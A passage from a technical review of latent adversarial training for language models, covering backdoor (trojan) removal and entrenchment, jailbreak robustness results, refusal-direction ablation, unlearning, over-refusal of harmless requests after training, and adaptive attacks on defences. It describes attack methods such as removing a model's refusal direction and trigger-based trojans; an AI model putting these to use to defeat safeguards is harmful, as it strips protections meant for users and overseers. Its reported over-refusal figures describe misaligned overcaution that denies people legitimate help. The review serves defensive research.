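$$\text{LAT:}\quad \min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

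This version is untargeted, because the adversary only tries to make the right answer less likely. A training step goes as follows.

1. Run a batch of ordinary examples through the network up to the chosen layer, and record the activations there.
2. Use PGD to find a perturbation of those activations that raises the loss, keeping its length within ε.
3. Clip the perturbed activations to the range between the lowest and highest values in the unperturbed batch.
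4. Run the remaining layers on the result, and update the parameters so that the network gives the right answer anyway.

The adversary attacks the current model at every training step, so its attacks adapt as the model changes. In language models, Casper and colleagues attacked the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. This worked better than attacking the queries, keys and values in the attention mechanism.

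They chose the layer by trying several. In the image classifier, they attacked the activations just before the final pooling step. In the transformers, early layers worked best, such as layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. This partly conflicts with the idea that more abstract layers are better targets. Early layers may work better because changes there can affect more of the network's later computation.

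Neurons within a layer also differ in scale, which makes the radius harder to choose. A change of 1 is large for a neuron that normally varies by 0.1 but small for one that normally varies by 10. Casper and colleagues tried scaling each neuron's change by how much it normally varies, but found no clear difference in the results.

### How LAT could remove a trojan

Suppose a trojaned model has a hidden feature h that is 0 on ordinary inputs and 1 when the trigger is present, and the model misbehaves when h reaches 1. An adversary with a radius of 1 can set h to 1 on an ordinary input and cause the misbehaviour without knowing the trigger. Training then teaches the later layers to give the right answer even when h is 1. If the real trigger still sets h to 1 after training, it no longer causes the misbehaviour. An adversary with a radius of 0.9 could raise h only to 0.9, so it would not find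 the misbehaviour and the trojan would remain.

In step 3, Casper and colleagues clip all the neurons to one shared range, so h can reach 1 as long as some other activation does. Clipping each neuron to its own range would stop the adversary from moving h at all, because h is 0 throughout a clean batch.

An adversary can miss a trojan even if each neuron involved needs only a small change. Suppose the trigger raises 100 neurons by 1 each, and the model misbehaves only when all 100 have risen by that much. The full change has a length of √100 = 10, so an adversary with a radius of 1 can raise all 100 neurons by only 0.1 each. A radius of 10 would be enough, but it would also allow many hidden states that no input can produce.

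PGD can also miss a trojan within its radius. If h has no effect on the later layers until it reaches 1, a small increase from 0 doesn't change the loss, so the gradient doesn't show that h matters.

### Testing LAT on unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues tested LAT on image classification, text classification and text generation. For each task, they planted trojans in a model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of three methods: LAT, ordinary adversarial training, or random perturbations of the hidden activations. The random perturbations were the same size as LAT's, so this control shows whether random noise works as well as adversarial perturbations.

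Adversarial training and LAT can each trade ordinary performance for robustness, so comparing one model from each could be misleading. Casper and colleagues ran every method with several radii and saved models at several points in training. They plotted ordinary performance against robustness and drew a Pareto curve through the models that no other model beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. A larger area under the curve means better trade-offs.

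The image experiment used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, with eight trojans. Four were triggered by a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, and four by a natural feature already present in some images. After one pass of training on clean ImageNet data, Casper and colleagues tested the models on the triggers and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. LAT produced every model on the Pareto curves, outperforming adversarial training and random perturbations.

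For text classification, they used Redwood's injury data and planted eight mislabeled sentences, repeating each 250 times. For example, a sentence about people killed in an AI incident was labeled "non-injurious". In the text experiments, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the embeddings. The table shows how much more LAT improved the area under the Pareto curve than adversarial training did.

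| Task | Measure of robustness | LAT's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Accuracy under 18 unfamiliar attacks | 68% |
| Images | Accuracy with patch triggers | 68% |
| Images | Accuracy with natural-feature triggers | 1.5% |
| Text classification | Performance on human-written attacks | 1.1% |
| Text classification | Performance on the mislabelled sentences | 1.0% |

LAT's large gains are all on images, where it was compared with training against perturbed pixels. On text, its advantage over training against perturbed embeddings was small and appeared mainly in models that balanced ordinary performance and robustness most evenly.

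Pixel-based adversarial training also made most of the saved image models less accurate under the unfamiliar attacks. This helps explain the size of LAT's advantage and shows that training against one kind of attack can make a model more vulnerable to others.

### When training entrenches a trojan

For the text-generation experiment, Casper and colleagues used Llama-2-7b-chat and two datasets of good and bad responses, Anthropic-HH and BeaverTails. They first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, including eight trojans. Each trojan made the model produce a particular nonsense sentence after a keyword such as "alpha". They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples, applying LAT at layer 4 of 32, and measured how well it had forgotten the undesirable text and the trojans.

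On BeaverTails, LAT was better than adversarial training at making the model forget undesirable text. On Anthropic-HH, the methods barely differed, probably because the good and bad responses were too similar. LAT removed trojans better on Anthropic-HH, but adversarial training removed them better on BeaverTails, even though both datasets had the same trojans. Trojan removal on BeaverTails was the only experiment in which adversarial training generally beat LAT.

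Some runs strengthened the trojans, making the model more likely to produce the nonsense sentence after the keyword. This happened with LAT, adversarial training and even random perturbations, depending on the settings and on when training stopped, so trojans can become entrenched without an adversary. None of the training examples contained the keywords, so the model's response to the keywords could change in either direction.

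A developer who didn't know the keyword wouldn't see this happen. Perturbing hidden activations therefore doesn't reliably prevent the problem found in *Sleeper Agents*. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training. They didn't test it against jailbreaks.

### Aiming at a particular behaviour

An untargeted adversary can raise the loss by making the model produce nonsense, which may have little to do with the failure that worries the developer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the adversary a specific bad output to aim for. To make a model resist jailbreaks, they paired each harmful request x with a harmful answer t and a refusal r. The adversary changes δ to minimise the first loss below, and training changes the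 model to minimise the second:

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log p_\theta(t\mid f(x)+\delta)-\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(r\mid f(x)+\delta)\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{defence}}=-\log p_\theta(r\mid f(x)+\delta)-\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(t\mid f(x)+\delta)\bigr)$$

The two losses are the same except that the harmful answer and the refusal are swapped. The second is also R2D2's loss, applied to altered activations instead of altered text. A further term, computed without any attack, protects ordinary performance. It either trains the model on ordinary conversations or penalises changes from the model's original predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the penalty.

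The adversary perturbs the activations for the prompt but not those for the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by attacking four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own perturbation radius. For jailbreaks, they attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 and also trained against perturbed embeddings.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Ordinary refusal training uses the same pairs of answers but no adversary. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance and also uses GCG.

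| Measure | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests without an attack | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Refusal training without an adversary achieved much of the gain but made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. Adding the attacks to training reduced the number of jailbreaks that still succeeded, but also lowered the MMLU score by about two and a half points. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of attacking the hidden layers from that of attacking the embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues tested that on Llama 2 7B, where training against embedding attacks alone had already brought every success rate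 down to 4.3% or less. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness, but there was little room for improvement.

They also tried untargeted LAT, which doesn't aim at harmful answers, on Llama 3. Compared with targeted LAT, it did less damage to general ability and was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks, but it was much less robust against prefilling and GCG.

These success rates depend heavily on the automatic grader. The table uses StrongReject, which is designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. With HarmBench's grader, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 54% instead of 8.9%. The comparisons between training methods were much the same with both graders. Sheshadri and colleagues also manually jailbroke their robust Llama 3 model, using an innocent-sounding history question that ended with a request for instructions for making a Molotov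 cocktail.

Sheshadri and colleagues counted forward and backward passes on Llama 2 and found that R2D2 used 6,558 times as many as plain refusal training, while their method, LAT, used nine times as many. R2D2 therefore needed over 700 times as many passes as LAT, but only about 36 times as many processor-hours. LAT did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one of the measures.

### Removing trojans without their triggers

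Sheshadri and colleagues next tried to remove trojans from five language models that other researchers had built for a competition. Each model normally refused harmful requests but complied when a particular trigger was present. In this experiment, the developer doesn't know the trigger but knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like.

The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. With LAT, the model has to favour the harmless answer r over the harmful answer t even when its activations are perturbed:

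$$L_{\text{defence}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid f(x)+\delta)}{p_0(r\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(t\mid f(x)+\delta)}{p_0(t\mid x)}\right)$$

Here p₀ is the original model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the two answers' relative probability. The adversary minimises the same loss with r and t swapped. Training alternated between these pairs and unattacked pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers.

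A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores meaning safer answers. The table gives the scores for four of the triggers.

| Trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
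| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

LAT greatly weakened all of these trojans, while DPO alone left the models with negative scores. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone made the trojan stronger. The triggers still had some effect after LAT, especially "ILoveAppleJuice", which lowered the score by almost four points. Adding LAT to DPO lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point.

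Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models with approximate triggers that a team of testers had reconstructed. These generally improved the results with LAT a little further. Even with these triggers, DPO without LAT failed on most of the models.

Sheshadri and colleagues show that LAT can weaken a trojan without using its trigger, which adversarial training on real inputs had failed to do. They suggest that LAT solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but they knew that the trojans unlocked harmful answers, so they could aim the adversary at text of that kind. A developer who doesn't know what a hidden behaviour looks like can't choose such a target, and in Casper and colleagues' experiments, untargeted LAT sometimes entrenched trojans.

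### Removing knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. It is a useful test of LAT because knowledge can remain in a model after it stops appearing in the outputs. In Sheshadri and colleagues' version, the adversary perturbs the activations to make the unwanted text more probable, and training makes that text less probable under the attack.

They first tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B, and tested for remaining knowledge with questions in Spanish, jailbreak prompts and prompts containing extracts or summaries of the books. With summaries in the prompt, the model's familiarity score was 0.575 before unlearning, 0.116 after unlearning without LAT and 0.039 after unlearning with it. Adding LAT also lowered the MMLU score from 45.6 to 43.9.

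A harder test used multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology. The original model, Zephyr 7B, got 62.5% right. Gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of the unwanted text, reduced the score to 37.4%. With LAT, the score fell to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

But much of the knowledge was easy to recover. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model on just two examples of the forgotten text, repeated up to 20 times. The score rose to 63.0% for gradient ascent alone and 55.4% with LAT. Across all their tests on biology and cybersecurity, this retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it.

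LAT therefore made the knowledge somewhat harder to recover but didn't erase it. This weakens one of the main arguments for attacking hidden activations, that it might remove an unwanted ability instead of suppressing it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their results support this idea but don't confirm it.

### Attacking the refusal direction

Other researchers have looked at what LAT changes inside a model. Their work builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a language model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its residual stream. To find the direction, a researcher averages the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and subtracts one average from the other. If r̂ is that direction with length 1, an attacker who can edit the activations removes it from each vector x by computing

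$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x)$$

For example, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), x′ is (0, 4). Removing the direction makes many models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

In 2024, Yu and colleagues built this attack into a method called refusal feature adversarial training. The adversary removes the refusal direction from the model's activations, and the model has to learn to refuse harmful requests anyway. Removing the direction takes only a simple calculation instead of a PGD search. But the adversary has only one kind of attack, so the method depends on other attacks working in much the same way.

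In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how untargeted LAT changes this direction. They compared the original Llama 2 7B chat model with two other versions, one trained against perturbed embeddings and one against perturbed activations at layer 4. For each model, they took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and measured the difference in activations within each pair. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions that accounted for most of the variation in those differences.

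They expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, but the two strongest directions accounted for more of the variation after LAT, not less.

| Model | Strongest direction | Second direction | Refusals after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

The last column shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused after Abbas and colleagues removed its own refusal direction. Embedding training helped most against this attack. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT left the model more vulnerable than the original, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% for LAT and 16.9% to 23.9% for the original). The data better support the weaker conclusion that LAT did not help against this attack.

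The refusal direction from the LAT model was the most effective for attacking all three models. Abbas and colleagues take this to mean that LAT produces a clearer representation of refusal, which an attacker can exploit. The LAT model was more robust to the direction from the original model, so testing it only with that direction would have made it look safer than it was. These results come from one underlying model and one attack, and the attack requires access to the model's internals.

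### Reducing the computation

Even in LAT, the adversary has to run much of the model many times, and with eight PGD steps the attack takes up about two-thirds of the computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made both the attack and the defence smaller. The paper used language models turned into classifiers, such as one that decides whether a film review is positive.

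On the defence side, they froze the model and trained only a small correction to its activations:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

The matrix R picks out a few directions in the activation vector h. The correction replaces h's values along those directions with Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. In the main tests on film reviews, the number of parameters trained for this correction was between 0.007% and 0.02% of the model's parameter count.

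To find a perturbation, He and colleagues searched on a reduced copy of the model, then applied the result to the full one. They made the copy by removing a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. To choose which neurons to remove, they scored each one by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. A neuron that is very active but has no effect on the loss scores 0 and is among the first removed.

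The table shows how often GCG changed the classification of film reviews.

| Model | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | Reduced LAT | Computation saved compared with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% | 31% |

Full LAT was the most robust method on all three models. This is some of the best evidence that attacking hidden layers works better than attacking embeddings, but full LAT also updated every parameter, while CAT updated less than 1% of them. The reduced method used on average 29.6% less computation than full LAT and 57% to 74% less peak memory, but GCG succeeded against it much more often. On Qwen, even random suffixes changed 38% of the reduced method's classifications, compared with 6% for full LAT.

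In two further tests on Pythia, the reduced method's effectiveness against GCG, which adds text to the end of the input, depended on how many tokens were corrected. Correcting only the last token left GCG's success rate at 61%. Correcting the last 20 tokens cut it to 26%, because attention had been carrying the attack over from unprotected tokens.

The second test varied the reduced copy. Removing a quarter of its neurons raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, but removing half raised it to 89%. Removing a random quarter raised it to 95%, almost the same as with no defence. An attack that works on a badly chosen copy may have little effect on the full model, which then learns little from it.

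### Training on personality statements

Targeted LAT normally needs a large collection of harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", none of which explicitly mention harm. In this method, called latent personality alignment (LPA), the model learns to answer every statement with "I do not agree with this statement", while the adversary perturbs its activations to make it agree.

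The standard LAT in the comparison used 4,947 harmful requests, about 75 times as many examples as LPA. It also used 165,297 ordinary conversations to preserve the model's abilities, while LPA used none. LPA attacked the embeddings and four hidden layers, and each run took minutes on a single GPU.

On Qwen3 8B, 30 training steps brought attack success rates close to zero for plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak, with little change on tests of ability. Merzouk and colleagues stopped training with each method when the model's ability began to fall, so standard LAT produced a less robust model in this comparison than it could have. On Llama 3 8B, the two methods made the model about equally robust to jailbreaks, but LAT did better on plain harmful requests. On Mistral 7B, eight steps of LPA cut attack success by an average of 82%.

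The Qwen model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. It originally refused 53% of them, then 66% after LPA and 99% after LAT with a similar level of robustness.

It is less clear that the personality traits themselves cause the improvement. When Merzouk and colleagues reversed or shuffled the desired answers, or used statements unrelated to safety, the model could still become hard to attack, but it lost much more of its general ability. The choice of statements therefore matters more for preserving general ability than for achieving robustness. Every answer in the main version is also a form of disagreement, so the model may be learning something close to an ordinary refusal. Merzouk and colleagues propose checking this by comparing the direction LPA strengthens with the refusal direction.

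An earlier version of the work, *Latent Personality Alignment* (LPA; Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), used 45 positive statements and 21 negative ones and had less consistent results. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 27% to 0%. On Llama 2 7B, it fell only from 40% to 34%, and LPA barely helped against other jailbreaks.

Standard LAT stopped nearly every attack on that Llama 2 model, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 78% to 13%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their LAT version of the same model answered 96%. The two studies used different requests, but the size of the gap suggests that LAT's side effects depend a lot on how developers configure it.

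Le and colleagues also found that their version of LPA refused 97.3% of harmless requests that sound harmful, almost as many as LAT's 99.6%. Merzouk and colleagues later reported 66% for Qwen with negative statements only. Both the model and the training set differ, so it isn't clear which accounts for the lower rate. Merzouk and colleagues also note that they didn't build an attack aimed at LPA, and that nobody has tested whether 66 statements are enough for models with more than 8 billion parameters.

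## How far robustness to relaxed attacks carries over to real inputs

Casper and colleagues train against latent attacks to prevent failures that real inputs might cause. This works only if robustness to perturbed latent states carries over to the states that real inputs produce.

### The inclusion argument

If every real input produces a state in the adversary's set Z, and the model behaves acceptably from every state in Z, then it behaves acceptably on every real input. This argument is the strongest reason to expect robustness to relaxed attacks to carry over to real inputs, and certified bounds rely on it. Casper and colleagues appeal to similar reasoning when they suggest that latent adversarial training (LAT) could support stronger assurances in high-stakes uses.

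However, embedding and activation training don't establish either premise. At best, they make the loss small for the perturbation that the search found around each training example. The inclusion argument also requires the state of every real input to lie within ε of some training example's state, which may not be true. Suppose a model's hidden state is a single number h. Training uses two harmful requests, at h = 0 and h = 1, with a radius of 0.5, so it covers states from −0.5 to 1.5. A model that refuses everywhere in this range can still comply when an attacker rewords a request and h becomes 3.

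Attacks that add text to a prompt fall outside the set whatever the radius, because the longer prompt has more vectors at every layer.

The search can also miss bad states within the permitted set. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) removed the radius when they retrained CAT in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, and limited the adversary only by its number of steps. The adversary could then in principle reach any embedding, but a few gradient steps explore only a small part of the space. The second premise would probably be false for such a large set anyway, because Xhonneux and colleagues broke every model they tested once they removed the limit on ε.

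A model might behave unacceptably even if its loss is low throughout Z. The loss in CAT and targeted LAT measures the probability of particular harmful answers and refusals, but a model can express the same harmful content in many other ways. Training may also change the activations that real inputs produce, so a set that covered those activations before training may not cover them afterwards.

Robustness may still carry over to real inputs, and training against perturbed embeddings often makes GCG less effective. But each result is evidence about the attacks tested, and the inclusion argument doesn't justify extending it to other attacks.

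### The cost of covering too much

A larger radius would include the reworded request in the training set, but it can also include harmless requests. In the example, a radius of 2 covers states from −2 to 3. If a harmless question produces h = −2, adversarial training pushes the model to refuse from that state, while the loss on ordinary conversations pushes it to answer. No model can do both, so the result depends on the weight of each loss.

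Training on states that no input produces can also waste capacity. If real inputs never put h between 1.5 and 2.5, learning to refuse in that range doesn't make the model safer, and it may change how the model handles nearby states that do occur. The clipping that Casper and colleagues use removes extreme values but still permits combinations of ordinary values that never occur together.

There is some evidence that training with perturbations makes models refuse more harmless requests. In *MixAT*, Dékány and colleagues trained models on reworded harmful requests, with and without embedding attacks. The table shows how many of XSTest's harmless requests each model answered.

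| Model | Original | Reworded requests only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 98.8% | 94.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 84.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2% | 71.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.8% | 92.0% | 47.2% |

Adding embedding attacks increased refusals on every model but also made the models much more robust, so the extra refusals may come from stronger refusal training. R2D2 supports this explanation because it trains only on real text, yet its model answered just 33.6% of the XSTest requests, fewer than any other version of Zephyr in the comparison. Unreachable states therefore can't be the only cause of over-refusal, and these tests don't show how much such states contribute.

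### Text, embeddings and activations under one protocol

Dékány and colleagues also compared R2D2, CAT and LAT on the same 40 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for GCG, PAIR and the best result across seven tests, followed by measures of ability, over-refusal and cost. It includes two versions of LAT, one that penalizes changes from the original model's predictions and one that trains on ordinary conversations.

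| Model and training | Adversary changes | GCG | PAIR | At least one of seven | MMLU | XSTest answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | – | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 56.2 | 98.8% | – |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | Text | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 56.1 | 33.6% | $192 (training time from the R2D2 paper) |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | Embeddings | 12.5% | 55% | 67.5% | 54.5 | 50.0% | $20 |
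| Zephyr 7B, LAT with penalty | Activations | 45% | 85% | 97.5% | 55.4 | 93.2% | $8 |
| Zephyr 7B, LAT with conversations | Activations | 20% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 22.9 | 38.4% | $8 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | – | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 60.8 | 98.0% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Embeddings | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% | 58.0 | 48.4% | $32 |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT as published | Activations | 0% | 20% | 40% | 58.3 | 63.6% | Not given |
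| Llama 3 8B, LAT retrained | Activations | 17.5% | 37.5% | 67.5% | 55.9 | 84.4% | $7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | – | 70% | 82.5% | 100% | 77.7 | 99.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | Embeddings | 5% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 76.5 | 52.4% | $57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LAT with penalty | Activations | 27.5% | 42.5% | 75% | 72.7 | 78.8% | $11 |

Training on text gave the best protection against the attack used in training. GCG never succeeded against R2D2, but human-written jailbreaks worked on 45% of requests and persuasive rewordings on 65%. The combined attack success rate was higher against R2D2 than against CAT, but only by four requests out of 40, which is too few to tell which was more robust overall.

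LAT was difficult to configure on Zephyr. The version with the penalty kept answering harmless requests but remained almost as easy to break as the original model. The version without the penalty was harder to break, but its MMLU score fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Damage may also not show up in MMLU scores alone. The version with the penalty lost less than a point on MMLU, but its score on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 81.0 to 50.3.

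The published LAT version of Llama 3 did much better than CAT on robustness and harmless requests. But Dékány and colleagues couldn't reproduce it with the public code, and their own version had a combined attack rate of 67.5%, compared with 40% for the published one. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that GCG succeeded in 2.5% of attempts against a published CAT version of Llama 3 and 22.5% against one they retrained. A method's results can therefore vary greatly between training runs and configurations.

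### What the training costs

The dollar figures in the table partly reflect the choice of processor. Training MixAT on Llama 3 cost an estimated $21.90 on three A100s but $8.30 on one H200, a newer processor. Dékány and colleagues ran CAT on A100s and LAT on an H200 for both Zephyr and Llama 3, which exaggerates LAT's cost advantage over CAT.

The comparison on Qwen is fairer because both methods used H200s. CAT took about 11.3 processor-hours and LAT 2.25. LAT took less time because it ran for 100 steps instead of 760. In this test, each step with LAT's activation attacks took longer, at about 81 processor-seconds compared with 54 for CAT.

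Both relaxed methods still need much less compute than R2D2, but these totals don't include tuning. Developers have to choose layers, radii and loss weights, and may need several training runs to find settings that work.

### Why results from different studies don't line up

Attack success rates for the same model can differ greatly between studies. The table gives four results for GCG against Llama 3 8B before any of the adversarial training described here.

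| Study | Harmful requests | GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 from HarmBench | 10% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Separate test set | 19.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | 39% |
| *MixAT* | 40 from HarmBench | 47.5% |

A low rate after training therefore means little without the original model's rate from the same study. Grading errors add further uncertainty. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated from a manual check that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successful may have been false positives.

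The ranking of methods against PAIR also differs between studies. On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded in 6.5% of attempts against R2D2 and 3.0% against a model trained on perturbed embeddings. On Zephyr, Dékány and colleagues found the reverse ranking, with PAIR succeeding in 7.5% of attempts against R2D2 and 55% against CAT, which also trains on perturbed embeddings. In both studies, R2D2 was more robust to GCG.

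The results don't consistently favor embeddings or activations either. The published LAT model beat CAT on Llama 3 in *MixAT*, while CAT did slightly better in the tests by Hu and colleagues. Full LAT also beat CAT in the experiments by He and colleagues, but those models classified text instead of answering requests, so their rates aren't comparable with the others.

### The distribution gap

Hu and colleagues argue that much of the remaining weakness comes from the training prompts. Existing methods search hard around each prompt, but a few thousand prompts can't represent all the ways people might ask for something harmful. A model can resist an optimised attack and still comply when someone translates or rewords the request.

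Let ℓ(x, y) be the worst loss within the permitted perturbations of a prompt x with harmful answer y. Developers want this loss to be low on average over the real distribution q, but training lowers its average over a finite dataset D:

$$R_{\text{real}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\bigl[\ell(x,y)\bigr],\qquad R_{\text{train}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[\ell(x,y)\bigr]$$

A better search brings the measured loss closer to the true ℓ for each prompt, but doesn't bring D closer to q. To improve D, Hu and colleagues developed distributional adversarial training (DAT). It uses a diffusion language model, which learns the joint distribution of prompts and answers, so it can generate likely prompts for a given answer.

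They generated 1,000 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best on the target model. This gave 1,600 training prompts from about 100,000 candidates. They then trained on these prompts with embedding attacks, as in CAT.

The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. The prompts in the "natural prompts" column come from the same kind of generator as DAT's training data. The XSTest scores aren't comparable with those from *MixAT*, where the original model answered 98% of the harmless requests, compared with 66% here. Circuit breakers is a related defence that trains a model to disrupt its internal representations of harmful content.

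| Training | GCG | PAIR | Natural prompts | At least one of five tests | MMLU | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 63.8 | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 63.7 | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 61.9 | 44.4% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 61.2 | 45.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 92% | 94% | 63.6 | 67.2% (XSTest was in its training data) |
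| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 23% | 88% | 64.4 | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 63.9 | 46.4% |

The earlier methods stopped most GCG and PAIR attacks, but natural prompts still jailbroke the models on at least 77% of requests. This is strong evidence that robustness near the training prompts doesn't extend to the full range of real prompts. On Qwen2.5 14B, the combined attack success rate was 93% for CAT, 75% for MixAT with GCG prompts and 18% for DAT.

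DAT needed both CAT and training on generated prompts. Each alone had a combined rate of 88%, but they failed on different attacks, and using both reduced the rate to 36%. DAT also answered fewer harmless requests than training on generated prompts alone (46.4% versus 53.6%).

DAT's advantage is harder to interpret because the natural prompts resemble its training data. Against GCG and PAIR, DAT was no better than MixAT with GCG prompts. A fairer test would use natural prompts from people or from a different kind of generator.

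### More prompts and better prompts

Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of natural prompts from 54% to 22%, with little change in refusals of harmless requests. Prompt quality also mattered. After adjusting for how often models answered harmless requests, Hu and colleagues found that training on the 16 best prompts stopped 78% of these attacks, while training on the 16 worst stopped only 39%. Even one good prompt per behaviour worked better than 16 poor ones, so the gain didn't come only from using more data.

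Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to train on generated prompts. Suppose the loss always lies between −M and M, and let d be the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts for the same harmful answer. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of prompts. Then

$$\bigl|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}\bigr|\le 2Md$$

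With M = 1 and d = 0.05, the average losses differ by at most 0.1. But developers can't easily measure d, because that requires knowing the distribution of real prompts. The loss in the experiments also has no fixed limit, because Hu and colleagues removed the cutoffs that CAT used. They trained on only the most effective prompts, which follow a different distribution from the generator's full output.

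The theorem also concerns an average, so it provides little information about rare failures. If one prompt in a billion contains a trojan's trigger, that prompt barely affects R_real, and a generator that imitates ordinary text is unlikely to produce it. DAT is therefore better suited to common jailbreaks than to the hidden failures that motivated relaxed adversarial training.

### Tests by stronger attackers

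Most of the attacks in these comparisons are standard programs that don't adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks that did adapt and used plenty of computation. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the grader hadn't wrongly counted them as successes.

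The study didn't include CAT or LAT. The method it tested that was most similar to LAT was circuit breakers, which the attackers broke on 100% of HarmBench requests. In earlier tests by Hu and colleagues, GCG succeeded against a circuit-breakers model only 3% of the time. The two studies used different requests, but the contrast shows that a single low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness.

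Two other defences, Meta SecAlign and StruQ, trained models to resist prompt injection. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, while the adaptive attacker succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested.

More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break some of the defences. As a group, they succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. The human attackers mainly faced defences against prompt injection, so these results don't measure how well a model trained with CAT or LAT would resist a person trying to jailbreak it over a long conversation.

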